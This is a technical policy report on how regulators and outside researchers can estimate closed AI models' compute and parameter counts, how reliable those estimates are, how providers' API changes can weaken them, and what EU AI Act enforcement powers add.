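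Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its model database, says that estimating compute can be difficult. The database therefore gives each estimate a confidence rating. Since June 2024, these ratings have corresponded to 90% confidence intervals, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, studied the relationship between capability and compute more directly. They first combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale. Each model has a capability and each benchmark has a difficulty:

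score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here too, σ is an S-shaped curve. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty and, with a slope of 1, about 73% when its capability is one unit higher. On this scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77, and GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting has 2.65.

The researchers then related capability to training compute, F:

capability = k × ln F + b

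The slope k is the amount that capability rises with the logarithm of compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues wanted to measure how fast algorithms improve, and they used models whose compute they could estimate separately. An outsider trying to find a closed model's compute would have to turn the equation round:

F = e^((capability − b) ÷ k)

This requires values for k and b, which the company doesn't publish. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, with only four models in each. The results differed, and because k is in the exponent, small differences have large effects. Here is how much more compute each value of k would imply for two pairs of models if their algorithms and data were equally good:

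| Family used to estimate k | k | GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 compared with June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 81 times | 2.2 times |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 133 times | 2.4 times |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | about 1,500 times | 3.8 times |

None of these ratios is a credible estimate. They assume equal algorithms and data, which is almost certainly false for GPT-4o and GPT-5, and GPT-5's high reasoning setting helped its scores. The calculation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet implies that Anthropic more than doubled its total training compute in four months for an update that kept the same model name. Better fine-tuning methods are at least as plausible an explanation for the improvement.

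Ho and colleagues also assume that k is the same at every scale, but they didn't have enough data to test this thoroughly. The largest closed models probably used far more compute than most of the Llama models behind the estimates of k, so an outsider applying k to them would again be extrapolating.

Estimates of training compute also depend on which benchmarks are used. Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, than their overall capability predicted, and lower on GeoBench, a test involving images. An outsider who used only SWE-bench Verified would therefore infer more compute for the same Claude model than one who used only GeoBench.

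### Why capability and compute diverge

The first difficulty is that algorithms keep improving. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, but their results range from no reduction to a fiftyfold one. Suppose a model released last year used 3 × 10²⁵ operations and a new model matches its capability. The central estimate for the new model would be 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the 10²⁵ threshold. The full range would be 6 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁵, or from about a seventeenth of the threshold to three times the threshold.

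Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate an existing larger one, makes the problem worse. The small model can be much more capable than its own training compute suggests, and the developer doesn't have to count the compute used to train the larger model. Erdil thought that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both probably distilled. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of algorithmic progress to avoid this distortion. An outsider can't do the same for closed models without knowing which ones are distilled.

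Synthetic data can instead make the legally relevant total larger than 6ND. Suppose a company uses a model to write ten versions of a text, keeps the best one and trains a new model of the same size on it. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, so the ten versions take 20N for each token the company keeps. Training on that token takes another 6N, for a total of 26N. If the company produced all 15 trillion tokens in the earlier example this way, the total would be 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 9 × 10²⁴.

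That is an extreme case, but it shows a limit that no better test could overcome. If the synthetic data were publicly accessible, the company wouldn't have to count the compute used to generate it. Two companies could train identical models on identical text, one using its own private data and the other a public collection. The first model's counted compute would be above 10²⁵ and the second's below it, even though both models gave exactly the same answers.

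Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. The model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. These attempts can require a lot of computation, but D in the formula normally covers only pretraining text. An outsider who sees only the finished model doesn't know how many attempts it made or how many the developer discarded.

Reinforcement learning can also improve performance in ways older trends don't predict. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, probably because companies adopted reasoning models quickly. These models gain some of their performance by doing more computation while answering, which adds nothing to training compute. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, has the same training compute as GPT-5.5 because they are the same model. If Pro scored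 higher on benchmarks, an estimate based on those scores would wrongly assign it more training compute.

### What a strong result justifies

A regulator still has reason to ask questions when a model is surprisingly strong for its declared compute. Suppose a company declares 3 × 10²⁴ operations, but its model clearly outperforms several recent models known to have used more than 10²⁵. The AI Office could ask how the company achieved this, how it calculated the total, and whether the total includes the operations used to generate private synthetic data. The company might truthfully answer that it distilled the model from a larger one, but officials would need the company's training records to check.

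A weak model doesn't prove that a company used little compute either. The company may have used poor data or inefficient algorithms, or trained the model for a specialised purpose that the benchmarks don't cover. It would still have to notify the Commission under the Act if it exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, although it could argue that the model shouldn't count as a systemic risk.

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk without establishing its training compute, and even when that compute is below the threshold. It only has to find that the model matches the most advanced ones in what it can do or in how much impact it has. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts appointed in June 2026. The panel discussed its initial work on evaluations and several types of risk at its second regular meeting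 on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Outside tests are much better suited to supporting a designation based on capabilities than to establishing compute, because they can measure capabilities directly.

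## When an estimate can contradict a disclosure

A regulator who wants to use an outside estimate to challenge a company's claim, for example that a model has 400 billion parameters, needs a rule for deciding when the two conflict. The test is the measurement together with this rule, which is fixed in advance and determines when to raise an alarm. Its false-alarm rate is the share of true claims that set off the alarm, and its detection rate is the share of false claims that do. Neither rate is enough to judge a test by itself, because a test that never raises an alarm has a false-alarm rate of zero but detects no false claims.

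### How false a declaration has to be

Suppose a company declares that its model has 400 billion parameters, and a test estimates 1 trillion, with a 90% margin of a factor of three in either direction, or 333 billion to 3 trillion. The declared figure falls within that range, so the test doesn't contradict it, even though the estimate is two and a half times as large. The test doesn't confirm the figure either, because declarations of 350 billion or 2.9 trillion would also have fallen within the range.

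Under this rule, the regulator flags a declaration when the estimate is more than three times the declared size or less than a third of it. A true declaration should be flagged 10% of the time, half in each direction. Suppose the true size is 1.2 trillion and the company declares 400 billion. The regulator would flag this only if the estimate were above 1.2 trillion. Since the estimate is as likely to fall below the true size as above it, the regulator would miss this threefold understatement half the time.

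To catch 95% of false declarations, the regulator would need the true size to be nine times the declared one. The table shows how many times too low a declaration has to be for different detection rates, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale:

| Detection rate | Margin of 3 | Margin of 3.2 | Margin of 5.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 4.6 | 9.9 |
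| 90% | 7.1 | 7.9 | 22 |
| 95% | 9 | 10 | 32 |

The margin of 3.2 comes from Li's revised knowledge test, and the margin of 5.7 comes from the two researchers who corrected the original version. They described 5.7 as the ratio between the top and bottom of the interval, but in their results it is the factor on each side of the estimate. Their range for GPT-5.5 is 256 billion to 8.3 trillion around an estimate of 1.46 trillion, so the top is about 32 times the bottom. With that margin, an estimate of 1 trillion would be compatible with any declaration from 175 billion to 5.7 trillion.

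The published margins may also be too narrow. Li's revised results include 100 entries for open models of known size, some of them the same model with and without reasoning. About 10 should fall outside the 90% margin, a factor of 3.2, but 14 do. Li calculated that margin from 93 models, after leaving out those that declined too many questions or that later training had damaged. A regulator couldn't know in advance whether a closed model belonged in either group.

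Li's test could raise a false alarm about a model like DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. The test estimates 1.5 trillion, with a lower limit of about 480 billion. If the model were closed and DeepSeek had declared its size truthfully, the company would appear to have declared less than a fifth of the real figure.

### How many alarms are right

Even a test with accurate margins can produce mostly wrong alarms if few companies make false claims. Suppose 5% of disclosures are false, the detection rate is 70% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. Out of 2,000 disclosures, 100 are false and the test flags 70 of them. It also flags 95 of the 1,900 true ones. Only 70 of the 165 alarms, or 42%, are right. In general:

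share of alarms that are right = (f × d) ÷ (f × d + (1 − f) × a)

Here f is the share of disclosures that are false, d is the detection rate and a is the false-alarm rate. With the detection rate kept at 70%, the result depends heavily on the other two:

| False disclosures | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 12% |
| 5% | 5% | 42% |
| 20% | 5% | 78% |
| 5% | 1% | 79% |

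Nobody knows how many disclosures about closed models are false, so a regulator can't calculate this share for real alarms. A single alarm would justify asking the company for an explanation, but it would be weak grounds for a penalty. Passing the test is also some evidence that a disclosure is true. In the first example, 30 of the 1,835 disclosures that pass are false, so a pass lowers the chance that a disclosure is false from 5% to 1.6%.

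Checking several claims per company makes false alarms more common. If a regulator runs five independent tests on each company, and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, about 23% of honest companies will fail at least one.

The number of alarms can indicate how common the problem is. Li cites an audit that used Model Equality Testing on 31 services offering Llama models and found that 11 gave different answers from Meta's published weights. If all 31 services had been honest, a false-alarm rate of 5% would have produced one or two alarms, so most of the 11 differences were probably real.

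The same arithmetic applies to Nikolić's test of which of two models is larger. About 91% of its positive results were correct, but the first model was larger in nearly half of the pairs tested. The published figures imply that the test gave a positive result for about 8% of the pairs in which the first model was not larger. If the first model were larger in only 5% of a regulator's comparisons, about 36% of the positive results would be correct.

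### Lower bounds and understatement

A lower bound on a model's size can contradict a declaration only if the declared size is below the bound. If a test establishes that a model has at least 405 billion parameters, a declaration of 200 billion must be false. A declaration of 10 trillion would be compatible with the bound even if it overstated the model's size.

A model can't store more than its parameters have room for, but it can easily store or reveal less if its developer used poor training data or taught it to decline questions. Li's errors fit this pattern. Of the 14 estimates outside the margin, 11 were too low and three were too high. A surprisingly low estimate is therefore weak evidence that a company exaggerated its model's size, while a surprisingly high one is better evidence that the company understated it, though DeepSeek V4 Flash shows that it isn't proof.

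This asymmetry suits a regulator worried about companies avoiding a legal threshold, since those companies would have a reason to understate a model's size. But only a large understatement would contradict the bound. The median of Nikolić's bounds for 16 open mixture-of-experts models was 31% of the true size, so a company could declare a third of the true size of a typical model in that group without contradicting the bound. MiMo-V2-Pro has a trillion parameters, and its developer could declare 120 billion.

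All 16 bounds were correct, which is encouraging, but 16 cases are too few to establish a very low false-alarm rate. If the method failed for 17% of such models, it would still get all 16 right about one time in 20.

### Comparing two models from one company

A company may claim that its new model is no larger than the old one. Checking this can be easier than estimating either size, because some errors affect both estimates equally. If a company's unusually good training data makes all its models look twice their true size, the estimated ratio between any two of them will still be correct.

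How much this helps depends on how strongly the errors in the two estimates are correlated. If each estimate has a threefold margin of error and the errors have correlation ρ, the margin for the ratio is a factor of 3^√(2(1 − ρ)). This is 1.6 when ρ is 0.9, 3 when ρ is 0.5, and 4.7 when ρ is 0, which is worse than the margin for a single model. Smith and colleagues found that size predicts recall much better within a model family than across families, which suggests that the errors are often correlated.

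Li's results for open models show how far this can be trusted:

| Larger and smaller model | True size ratio | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and 8B | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Scout | 3.7 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash, with reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash, without reasoning | 5.6 | 0.12 |

The first two are close, but the last reverses the order, making the smaller DeepSeek model appear about eight times as large as the bigger one. Changes in how often a model declines to answer can have a similar effect. Li's estimates for Claude Opus without reasoning rise from 892 billion parameters in version 4.5 to 1.3 trillion in 4.6, then fall to 538 billion in 4.7 and 236 billion in 4.8. Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals, not smaller models. A comparison is trustworthy only if the company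 trained both models to respond in much the same way.

Outsiders can also compare models to check whether one is based on the other. This matters because the European Commission's guidelines require a company to count the compute used for any earlier model whose weights it built on. Li measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to obscure questions that both got wrong. Unrelated models almost never do, and the median for models from different companies was zero. The share was 56% for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, and 89% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which fits Anthropic's description of 4.1 as an update made through further training.

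These comparisons often rest on very few questions, only nine for the two Opus models. Models can also share mistakes without sharing weights. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 gave the same wrong answer to 38% of 21 questions, above the 30% that Li treats as a sign of shared weights, possibly because text written by one model ended up in the other's training data. A high share of matching wrong answers is therefore a reason to ask a company about a model's origin, but it doesn't prove that two models have the same base.

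### Published sizes for GPT-4o

Several people have estimated the size of OpenAI's GPT-4o in different ways, which makes it a useful case. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, the research company's founder described GPT-4o as "roughly the same size, slightly smaller than DeepSeek V3". DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so this suggests something like 600 billion for GPT-4o, though Patel gave no number and didn't explain what he based the comparison on.

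| Source | Basis | Size | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | speed and price | 200 billion | 100 to 400 billion |
| Li, original | obscure facts | 720 billion | 241 billion to 2.1 trillion |
| Li, revised | obscure facts | about 390 billion | about 120 billion to 1.25 trillion |
| Sequoia Capital (Patel) | not stated | about 600 billion | none |
| Nikolić | famous texts | at least 111 billion | no upper limit |

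The revised paper gives GPT-4o's score but not its size, so the figure of 390 billion comes from applying the published curve to that score. The revision changed the scoring, removed ambiguous questions and refitted the curve, which together almost halved the estimate.

Suppose OpenAI declared 200 billion parameters. That would match Erdil's estimate, fall below Li's original range and lie inside the revised one. A regulator relying on Li's original paper would have challenged the declaration, then had to withdraw the challenge after the revision. A declaration of 50 billion would conflict with every figure in the table, and a declaration of 3 trillion would conflict with every figure except Nikolić's lower bound. Between about 120 billion and 1.25 trillion, whether a declaration looks false depends on which estimate the regulator uses.

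Estimates of relative size can also depend heavily on the method, even for two models from the same company. Erdil concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, but on Li's revised curve, GPT-4o's score corresponds to about 63% of GPT-4's size.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Meta's Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters. Nikolić's curve puts it at 37 billion and Li's revised test puts it at 35 billion, both about a third of its actual size. Someone who didn't know the actual size would probably find the agreement between the two estimates reassuring.

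Scout is a mixture-of-experts model, so Nikolić reports only a lower bound for it. But the two methods also tend to go wrong on the same models. Eleven open mixture-of-experts models appear in both studies, and the two methods' errors on them have a correlation of about 0.8 on a logarithmic scale. The sample is small, and Li ran several of the models with reasoning while Nikolić did not. Still, the correlation is high enough that a regulator shouldn't treat the two methods as independent evidence.

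The likely explanation is that both methods infer size from what a model remembers, so unusual training data can skew both estimates. The methods also share many calibration models. At least 15 of the 19 dense models used to fit Nikolić's curve appear in Li's results. If closed models as a group remember more than open models of the same size, both methods will overestimate their size, and the agreement between the estimates will hide the error.

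The two tests overlap only partly. Li's test puts Hermes 3 405B at only 22 billion parameters, while Nikolić's estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. The results can differ because a model that does badly on obscure questions can still continue a famous text.

A second result adds much more evidence when its errors are independent of the first's. In the earlier example, 42% of alarms were right. If a second test with the same error rates also raised an alarm, the chance that the disclosure was false would rise to 91% if the tests' errors were independent, but stay at 42% if the second test always made the same mistakes as the first. Averaging two estimates that each have a threefold margin of error would narrow the margin to a factor of 2.2 if their errors were independent, but only to 2.8 if their errors had a correlation of 0.8.

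Li suggests combining the knowledge test with estimates based on the cost of running a model. The two are more likely to be independent, because unknown training data distorts the knowledge test and unknown hardware distorts the cost estimates. But two estimates based on price, such as Erdil's and Thompson's for GPT-4o, shouldn't count as separate confirmations. The width, depth and parameter count that Ellis and colleagues estimate for a model shouldn't either, because the estimates of depth and parameter count depend on the estimate of width.

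### Which claims an outsider can check

Outsiders can check a claim most easily when the property directly affects what they observe and they have something reliable to compare it with. The table ranks common claims roughly from easiest to hardest to check on current services:

| Claim | What an outside test can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations don't share a cache | confirm or contradict it from response times | a missing speed-up proves little |
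| A host runs the open model it names | detect a very different substitute, even on 10% of requests | can miss an older release of the same model |
| A service hasn't changed since a given date | detect very small changes if the API returns log-probabilities | doesn't show what changed |
| The model has a particular width | measure it almost exactly if the API offers logit bias | the leading services have restricted the accurate method |
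| Full attention does little of the work on long prompts | distinguish a straight delay curve from a bent one | hardware and routing also affect the curve |
| One model is based on another | find shared wrong answers | few questions, and training data can overlap |
| A new model is no larger than the last | compare what the two remember | refusals can reverse the order |
| The parameter count is not understated | contradict a figure well below the true size | typical bounds are only about a third of that size |
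| The parameter count is a particular figure | detect errors of about four- to tenfold, 70% of the time | depends on scoring and calibration |
| The model has a particular depth | give a rough estimate | no better than guessing a common depth |
| The service stores its weights in a particular format | very little from text alone | honest software differences can be larger |
| A developer serves the closed model it documented | compare the service with its own past answers | outsiders have no trusted copy |
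| Training compute was below 10²⁵ operations | identify models that seem too capable for the declared figure | no published test measures the number of training tokens |

Width ranks high because the accurate method for estimating it works so well where it is available. Width would rank near the bottom for a service that returns no log-probabilities. The claim that a developer serves the model it documented would rank higher if a regulator had recorded that model's answers during an official evaluation, because the regulator would then have a trusted reference.

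## Changes by the provider that weaken or defeat outside tests

Most published accuracy figures come from tests of providers that weren't trying to hide anything. Nikolić explicitly assumes this and doesn't claim that the text-memorization method would work on a company that deliberately suppressed the evidence. Carlini and colleagues measured OpenAI's models with the company's permission, and Ellis and colleagues ran open models on their own machines. Cai and colleagues did consider dishonest providers and found selective or partial substitution hard to detect.

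Providers can also weaken a test without meaning to. Every outside test depends on some feature of a commercial service, and providers change those features to save money, improve the product or protect trade secrets.

### Token probabilities

The accurate width measurements of 2024 relied on customers being able to set a logit bias and see log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues and Finlayson and colleagues both discussed how companies could prevent such measurements:

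| Change | Effect on the measurement | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid using the two features in one request | makes it much more expensive | customers can't combine them |
| Remove log-probabilities only | makes it much more expensive | customers can't see how confident the model is |
| Remove logit bias | prevents it | customers have less control over the text |
| Replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens | prevents it | customers can ban a token but not make it more or less likely |
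| Limit logit-bias requests for each prompt | prevents it if nobody gets round the limit | the company has to track all its customers' requests |
| Add noise to the scores | prevents it if there is enough noise | the model may become less useful |
| Change the architecture | prevents it | the company needs a bigger output layer or a new model |

OpenAI and Google restricted using the two features together, which preserved most of what honest customers used. Carlini and colleagues estimate that having both features makes the measurement about ten times cheaper. Finlayson and colleagues put the cost of mapping the output layer of a model like GPT-3.5-turbo at $410 with log-probabilities and $16,384 without them, though the second figure assumes a less efficient method. They also point out that only the first mapping is this expensive, because whoever pays for it can publish the result for others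 to use.

A limit on requests is hard to design. A limit based on the model's width would reveal the width, so the company would need one limit for models of every size. To catch a person using many accounts, the company would also have to pool its records of all customers, which creates a privacy risk.

Changing the architecture can be very expensive. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, the usual output layer has about 410 million parameters. In one design that Carlini and colleagues describe, the final layer would have more than 10 billion. Finlayson and colleagues mention existing architectures without this weakness, but a company would have to train a new model to use one.

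Carlini and colleagues also showed that a company can make a finished model look wider than it is. They made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024. They suggested this as a way to protect trade secrets, but a company could also use it to pass a test with a false declaration. An honest company that used it for security would fail the test if it declared its model's true width.

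Despite the restrictions on logit bias, Ellis and colleagues' method, NightVision, can still roughly estimate a model's width from one log-probability per token. It can't measure the width of GPT-6 Astra, however, because it needs log-probabilities. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, it stated in its API changelog that the model doesn't support log-probabilities or custom temperatures.

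Custom temperatures matter because NightVision works better at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. In one of Ellis and colleagues' examples, raising the temperature cut the combined probability of the 100 most likely tokens from 68% to 14%. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2024 that temperature settings might reveal the scores in other ways. Security may therefore be one reason for OpenAI's decision, but the changelog doesn't give a reason.

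Removing log-probabilities also affects customers who use them to measure a model's confidence. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user asks whether there is another way to do this. According to another comment in the thread, OpenAI already alters the log-probabilities it returns to hide information about special tokens. This is only a user's claim, and an outsider would find it hard to check, but a test that relied on altered probabilities could give the wrong width for the model.

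### Response times, speed and price

Ellis and colleagues argue that response times "cannot easily be hidden". Adding the same delay to every response wouldn't change how the delay grows with prompt length, and a tester can average out random delays by repeating the test. To hide the growth completely, a company would have to make short prompts as slow as long ones. A 50,000-token prompt would then take 11.2 seconds instead of 0.95, based on Epoch AI's fitted curve for GPT-5.6 Terra.

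Few companies would want to slow their responses, because customers pay for speed. OpenAI charges twice the normal price for a mode that runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times as fast. Turning off caching would defeat tests that look for cached text, but it would also be costly. GPT-6.1 Sol customers pay $0.10 per million cached input tokens and $2 per million uncached ones, so repeated text would cost them 20 times as much without caching.

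Ordinary engineering is more likely to interfere with outside tests. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) explains that the company routes requests by geography, available capacity and chip type. Within a group of servers, it distributes them by load, prompt length and the availability of cached results. It constantly adjusts these rules, and it also tunes batching to prompt and answer length.

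Epoch AI timed GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, among other models, so some of the curvature it measured may come from routing or batching instead of attention.

Estimates based on output speed are easier to distort. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to improve the small draft model it uses for speculative decoding, which made token generation over 15% more efficient. It then announced an "Ultrafast" mode that runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times as fast as the standard service. An outsider who assumed that both modes ran on the same hardware and applied the memory-bandwidth bound to each could conclude that the faster mode used a model one-fourteenth the size.

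Prices can change just as suddenly. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. That cut would shrink the model's estimated size to a twenty-fifth of its previous value on Premoli and colleagues' curve for 2026, where doubling the price quadruples the estimate. OpenAI also gives discounts of 30% or 40% to customers who let it finish a request within two or eight hours. Regulators would learn almost nothing about the model from response times in that mode.

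### Stored knowledge

A company can make its model look smaller by training it to decline more questions. Li attributes the falling size estimates for recent Claude Opus models to refusals, but there is no evidence that Anthropic was trying to affect the test. Companies have good reasons to train models to decline more often, because customers may get fewer confident mistakes, though they also get fewer answers.

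Nikolić's method avoids questions about obscure facts but has similar weaknesses. A company might train a model to forget famous books for copyright reasons, or its safety filters might block passages from them. Heavy training for one purpose, such as programming, can also make a model forget literature. Any of these changes would lower the size estimate.

A lower bound would remain correct after such changes, but it would be less useful. A company that wants to understate its model's size would benefit, because the bound might fall below the false declaration and so not contradict it.

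Other changes can make a model look larger. Reasoning can help it work out the next word of a text it hasn't memorized, and web search lets it look up facts it hasn't stored. OpenAI's healthcare configurations, for example, can search a dedicated index of medical sources. A knowledge test that allowed search would partly measure the index, so it could produce a lower bound above the model's true size.

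Prices and rate limits can prevent a test. Nikolić left out Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's Pro models because they cost too much, and Qwen 3.5 Plus because of its rate limits. A regulator could afford the prices more easily than an academic, and could ask the company to raise the limits.

### Why innocent changes and evasion look alike

A company that wants to defeat a test can often do so with a change that other companies make for ordinary reasons:

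| What an outsider notices | Possible innocent reason | Possible evasive reason |
|---|---|---|
| The API stops returning log-probabilities | to make the model harder to copy | to prevent a width measurement |
| Delays on long prompts change | new routing or chips | to disguise the attention design |
| The model declines more questions | to reduce false answers | to make the model look smaller |
| The model quotes famous books less accurately | copyright concerns | to make the model look smaller |
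| Token probabilities shift | a software update | to serve a cheaper model |

Chauvin and colleagues designed their log-probability check to detect any lasting change, whatever the cause. This suits a customer who needs consistent results, but a regulator also has to know who made the change and why. The researchers mention three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok on X received a version with altered hidden instructions. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. An outsider who noticed only that the answers had changed couldn't have told whether the cause was a rogue employee, a bad update or a decision by the company's managers.

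Ordinary mistakes can also affect test results. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and three days later fixed a bug that had made them worse at understanding images. It advised customers whose work involved images to rerun their evaluations. Someone who tested the models on 23 September and again a week later might have suspected that OpenAI had replaced them. OpenAI published an explanation, but outsiders have to trust that such explanations are complete.

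### What happens when a test carries penalties

The curves that relate recall to size come from open models, whose developers had no reason to distort the results. If a regulator used these curves to impose fines, companies would have a reason to change their models' scores. A company wouldn't necessarily have to be dishonest to do this, since it could choose, from several reasonable refusal policies, the one that made its model look the right size. The relation between score and size would then no longer hold for that company's models.

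Companies would probably respond quickly to outside tests. OpenAI and Google restricted their APIs after researchers reported that they could use them to measure a model's width, although no regulator had threatened to use such measurements against the companies. A legal penalty would give companies a much stronger incentive to block tests.

Evasion would also make the remaining alarms less reliable. In the earlier example with 2,000 disclosures, 100 were false, and the test flagged 70 of these along with 95 true ones. If half of the 70 companies learned to avoid detection, the test would flag only 35 false disclosures but the same 95 true ones, and the share of alarms that were correct would fall from 42% to 27%. The honest companies, which would make up most of those under suspicion, might then start adjusting their own models to avoid false alarms.

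Keeping the questions secret would make it harder for a provider to prepare for a test, but it would also make mistakes in the test harder to find. Outside researchers found the scoring error and the 131 doubtful questions in Li's original study because they could examine the code and data. A company facing a penalty would reasonably want the same access.

### Conditions a regulator could set

A regulator could require the company to keep the model version, hardware and settings fixed during a test. It could also forbid special treatment of testers, or test through ordinary customer accounts without telling the company.

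Stable conditions would help most with measuring response times. Even using the same cached opening for every prompt made Epoch AI's measurements much steadier. OpenAI's customers can already control caching and choose a speed tier, and eligible customers can choose the region that processes a request. But customers can't choose the type of chip or stop OpenAI from changing its routing.

A regulator could ask the company to keep the chips, software and routing the same across tests. Timing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol under those conditions, for example, would help show whether OpenAI had changed the architecture between them. The regulator could also ask for access to log-probabilities and logit bias during the test, which would make it possible again to measure the model's width accurately.

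These arrangements require the company's cooperation, which outside tests were supposed to make unnecessary. They also create a special test environment, where a company could run the documented model while giving its customers a different one. The results would then apply only to the test environment. Stable conditions also can't undo a change to the model itself, such as training it to forget books.

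A ban on special treatment would address the first of these problems, but it would need a careful definition because companies already treat customers differently for legitimate reasons. For example, OpenAI gives approved security researchers access to models that other customers can't use, and it first offered Ultrafast mode only to selected customers. The ban would have to cover differences that depend on whether the customer is a tester. Outsiders would struggle to detect a violation, so the ban would work mainly as a deterrent unless the regulator could examine the company's records.

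Ordinary accounts are a way to check for special treatment without relying on the company's word. How well they hide the tester depends on the test:

| Test | Approximate number of requests |
|---|---|
| Chauvin and colleagues' log-probability check | 24 a day |
| Epoch AI's timing of GPT-5.6 and Claude models | 30 to 112 per model |
| IRIS, for model substitution | 80 |
| API-TAIL, for model substitution | 200 |
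| Li's original knowledge test | 1,400 questions |
| Nikolić's memorization test | 123,000 |
| NightVision's width estimate | 10 billion |

The smaller tests could easily pass as normal use. Chauvin and colleagues found that the choice of prompt hardly affected their check, so a regulator could avoid prompts that a company might recognize. Nikolić's test is much easier to spot because most of its 123,000 prompts come from a published list of 37 texts. NightVision's requests would be impossible to disguise, and OpenAI's API can reject traffic that increases too quickly.

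Ordinary accounts can reveal that a company treats testers differently, but they can't help if it has changed the service for everyone. A regulator using one would get no log-probabilities from GPT-6 Astra, for example, and would see the same refusals as any other customer.

A regulator would learn more by testing a model both under official test conditions and through an ordinary account than by doing either alone, because it could compare the answers. A large difference would justify investigating, although the comparison might miss an older release of the same model. Matching answers would be evidence that customers received the model the regulator had tested, but they wouldn't show whether the declared parameter count was true.

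## What regulators can demand and what inside access adds

Anyone who has a model's weights can count its parameters in minutes, and the European Commission can demand those weights. It could then check a company's figure against an exact count instead of an estimate that may be off by a factor of three. But by early December 2026, the Commission had publicly used only its mildest power, asking questions. US authorities have fewer powers to obtain such figures, and much of the inside access there depends on agreements with the companies.

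### Requests, evaluations and fines in the EU

The Commission normally starts with a request for information. It can ask for the documentation that the AI Act already requires, "or any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance, according to the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. This lets the Commission ask for a model's active parameters or the number format used in service, neither of which has a line on the EU's documentation form, if it needs them to assess compliance.

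If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, as the European Commission's *Article 92* page explains. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

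The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the details of evaluations and penalty proceedings. Under it, access can cover the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the weights, which Article 92 doesn't mention. Evaluators may also inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it, and they can get every level of access that the company's employees have.

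Several of these provisions would remove obstacles that outside testers face:

| Obstacle for an outside tester | What the Commission can require |
|---|---|
| no trusted copy of a closed model | access to the weights |
| unknown chips and routing | access to the hosting infrastructure |
| an API that withholds log-probabilities | access without constraints that materially impede the evaluation |
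| rate limits | a minimum speed and capacity |
| a company that can study the test questions | switching off logs that record the evaluators' access |

Switching off the logs hides what the evaluators ask, but the company still knows an evaluation is under way because it has to provide the access. The Commission would therefore need ordinary customer accounts as well, to check whether customers get the same model.

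The Commission can use these powers only if the access suits the purpose of the evaluation and the request states its legal basis and reasons, so it can't inspect companies at random. The rules on independence may also narrow the choice of experts, because the Commission has to consider any contracts an expert has had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts could count against evaluators who already work inside the companies.

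Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. The offences include intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. To fine a company over its parameter count, the Commission would therefore have to prove that the count was wrong and that the company had at least been careless, but not that it had lied. The Commission could prove the count wrong from the model's weights, but usually not from an outside estimate.

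A company can't avoid a fine by refusing access. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, lists refusal as an offence too, with the same maximum fine as for a false answer.

The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. The company then has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages. A draft of the regulation had allowed 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The company receives the documents the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see them in full under confidentiality terms.

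If the Commission relied on an outside estimate of a model's size, those experts could examine the data and the scoring rule. That scrutiny would weaken most of the published estimates. Two researchers who checked Li's original knowledge test found problems, and correcting them cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion.

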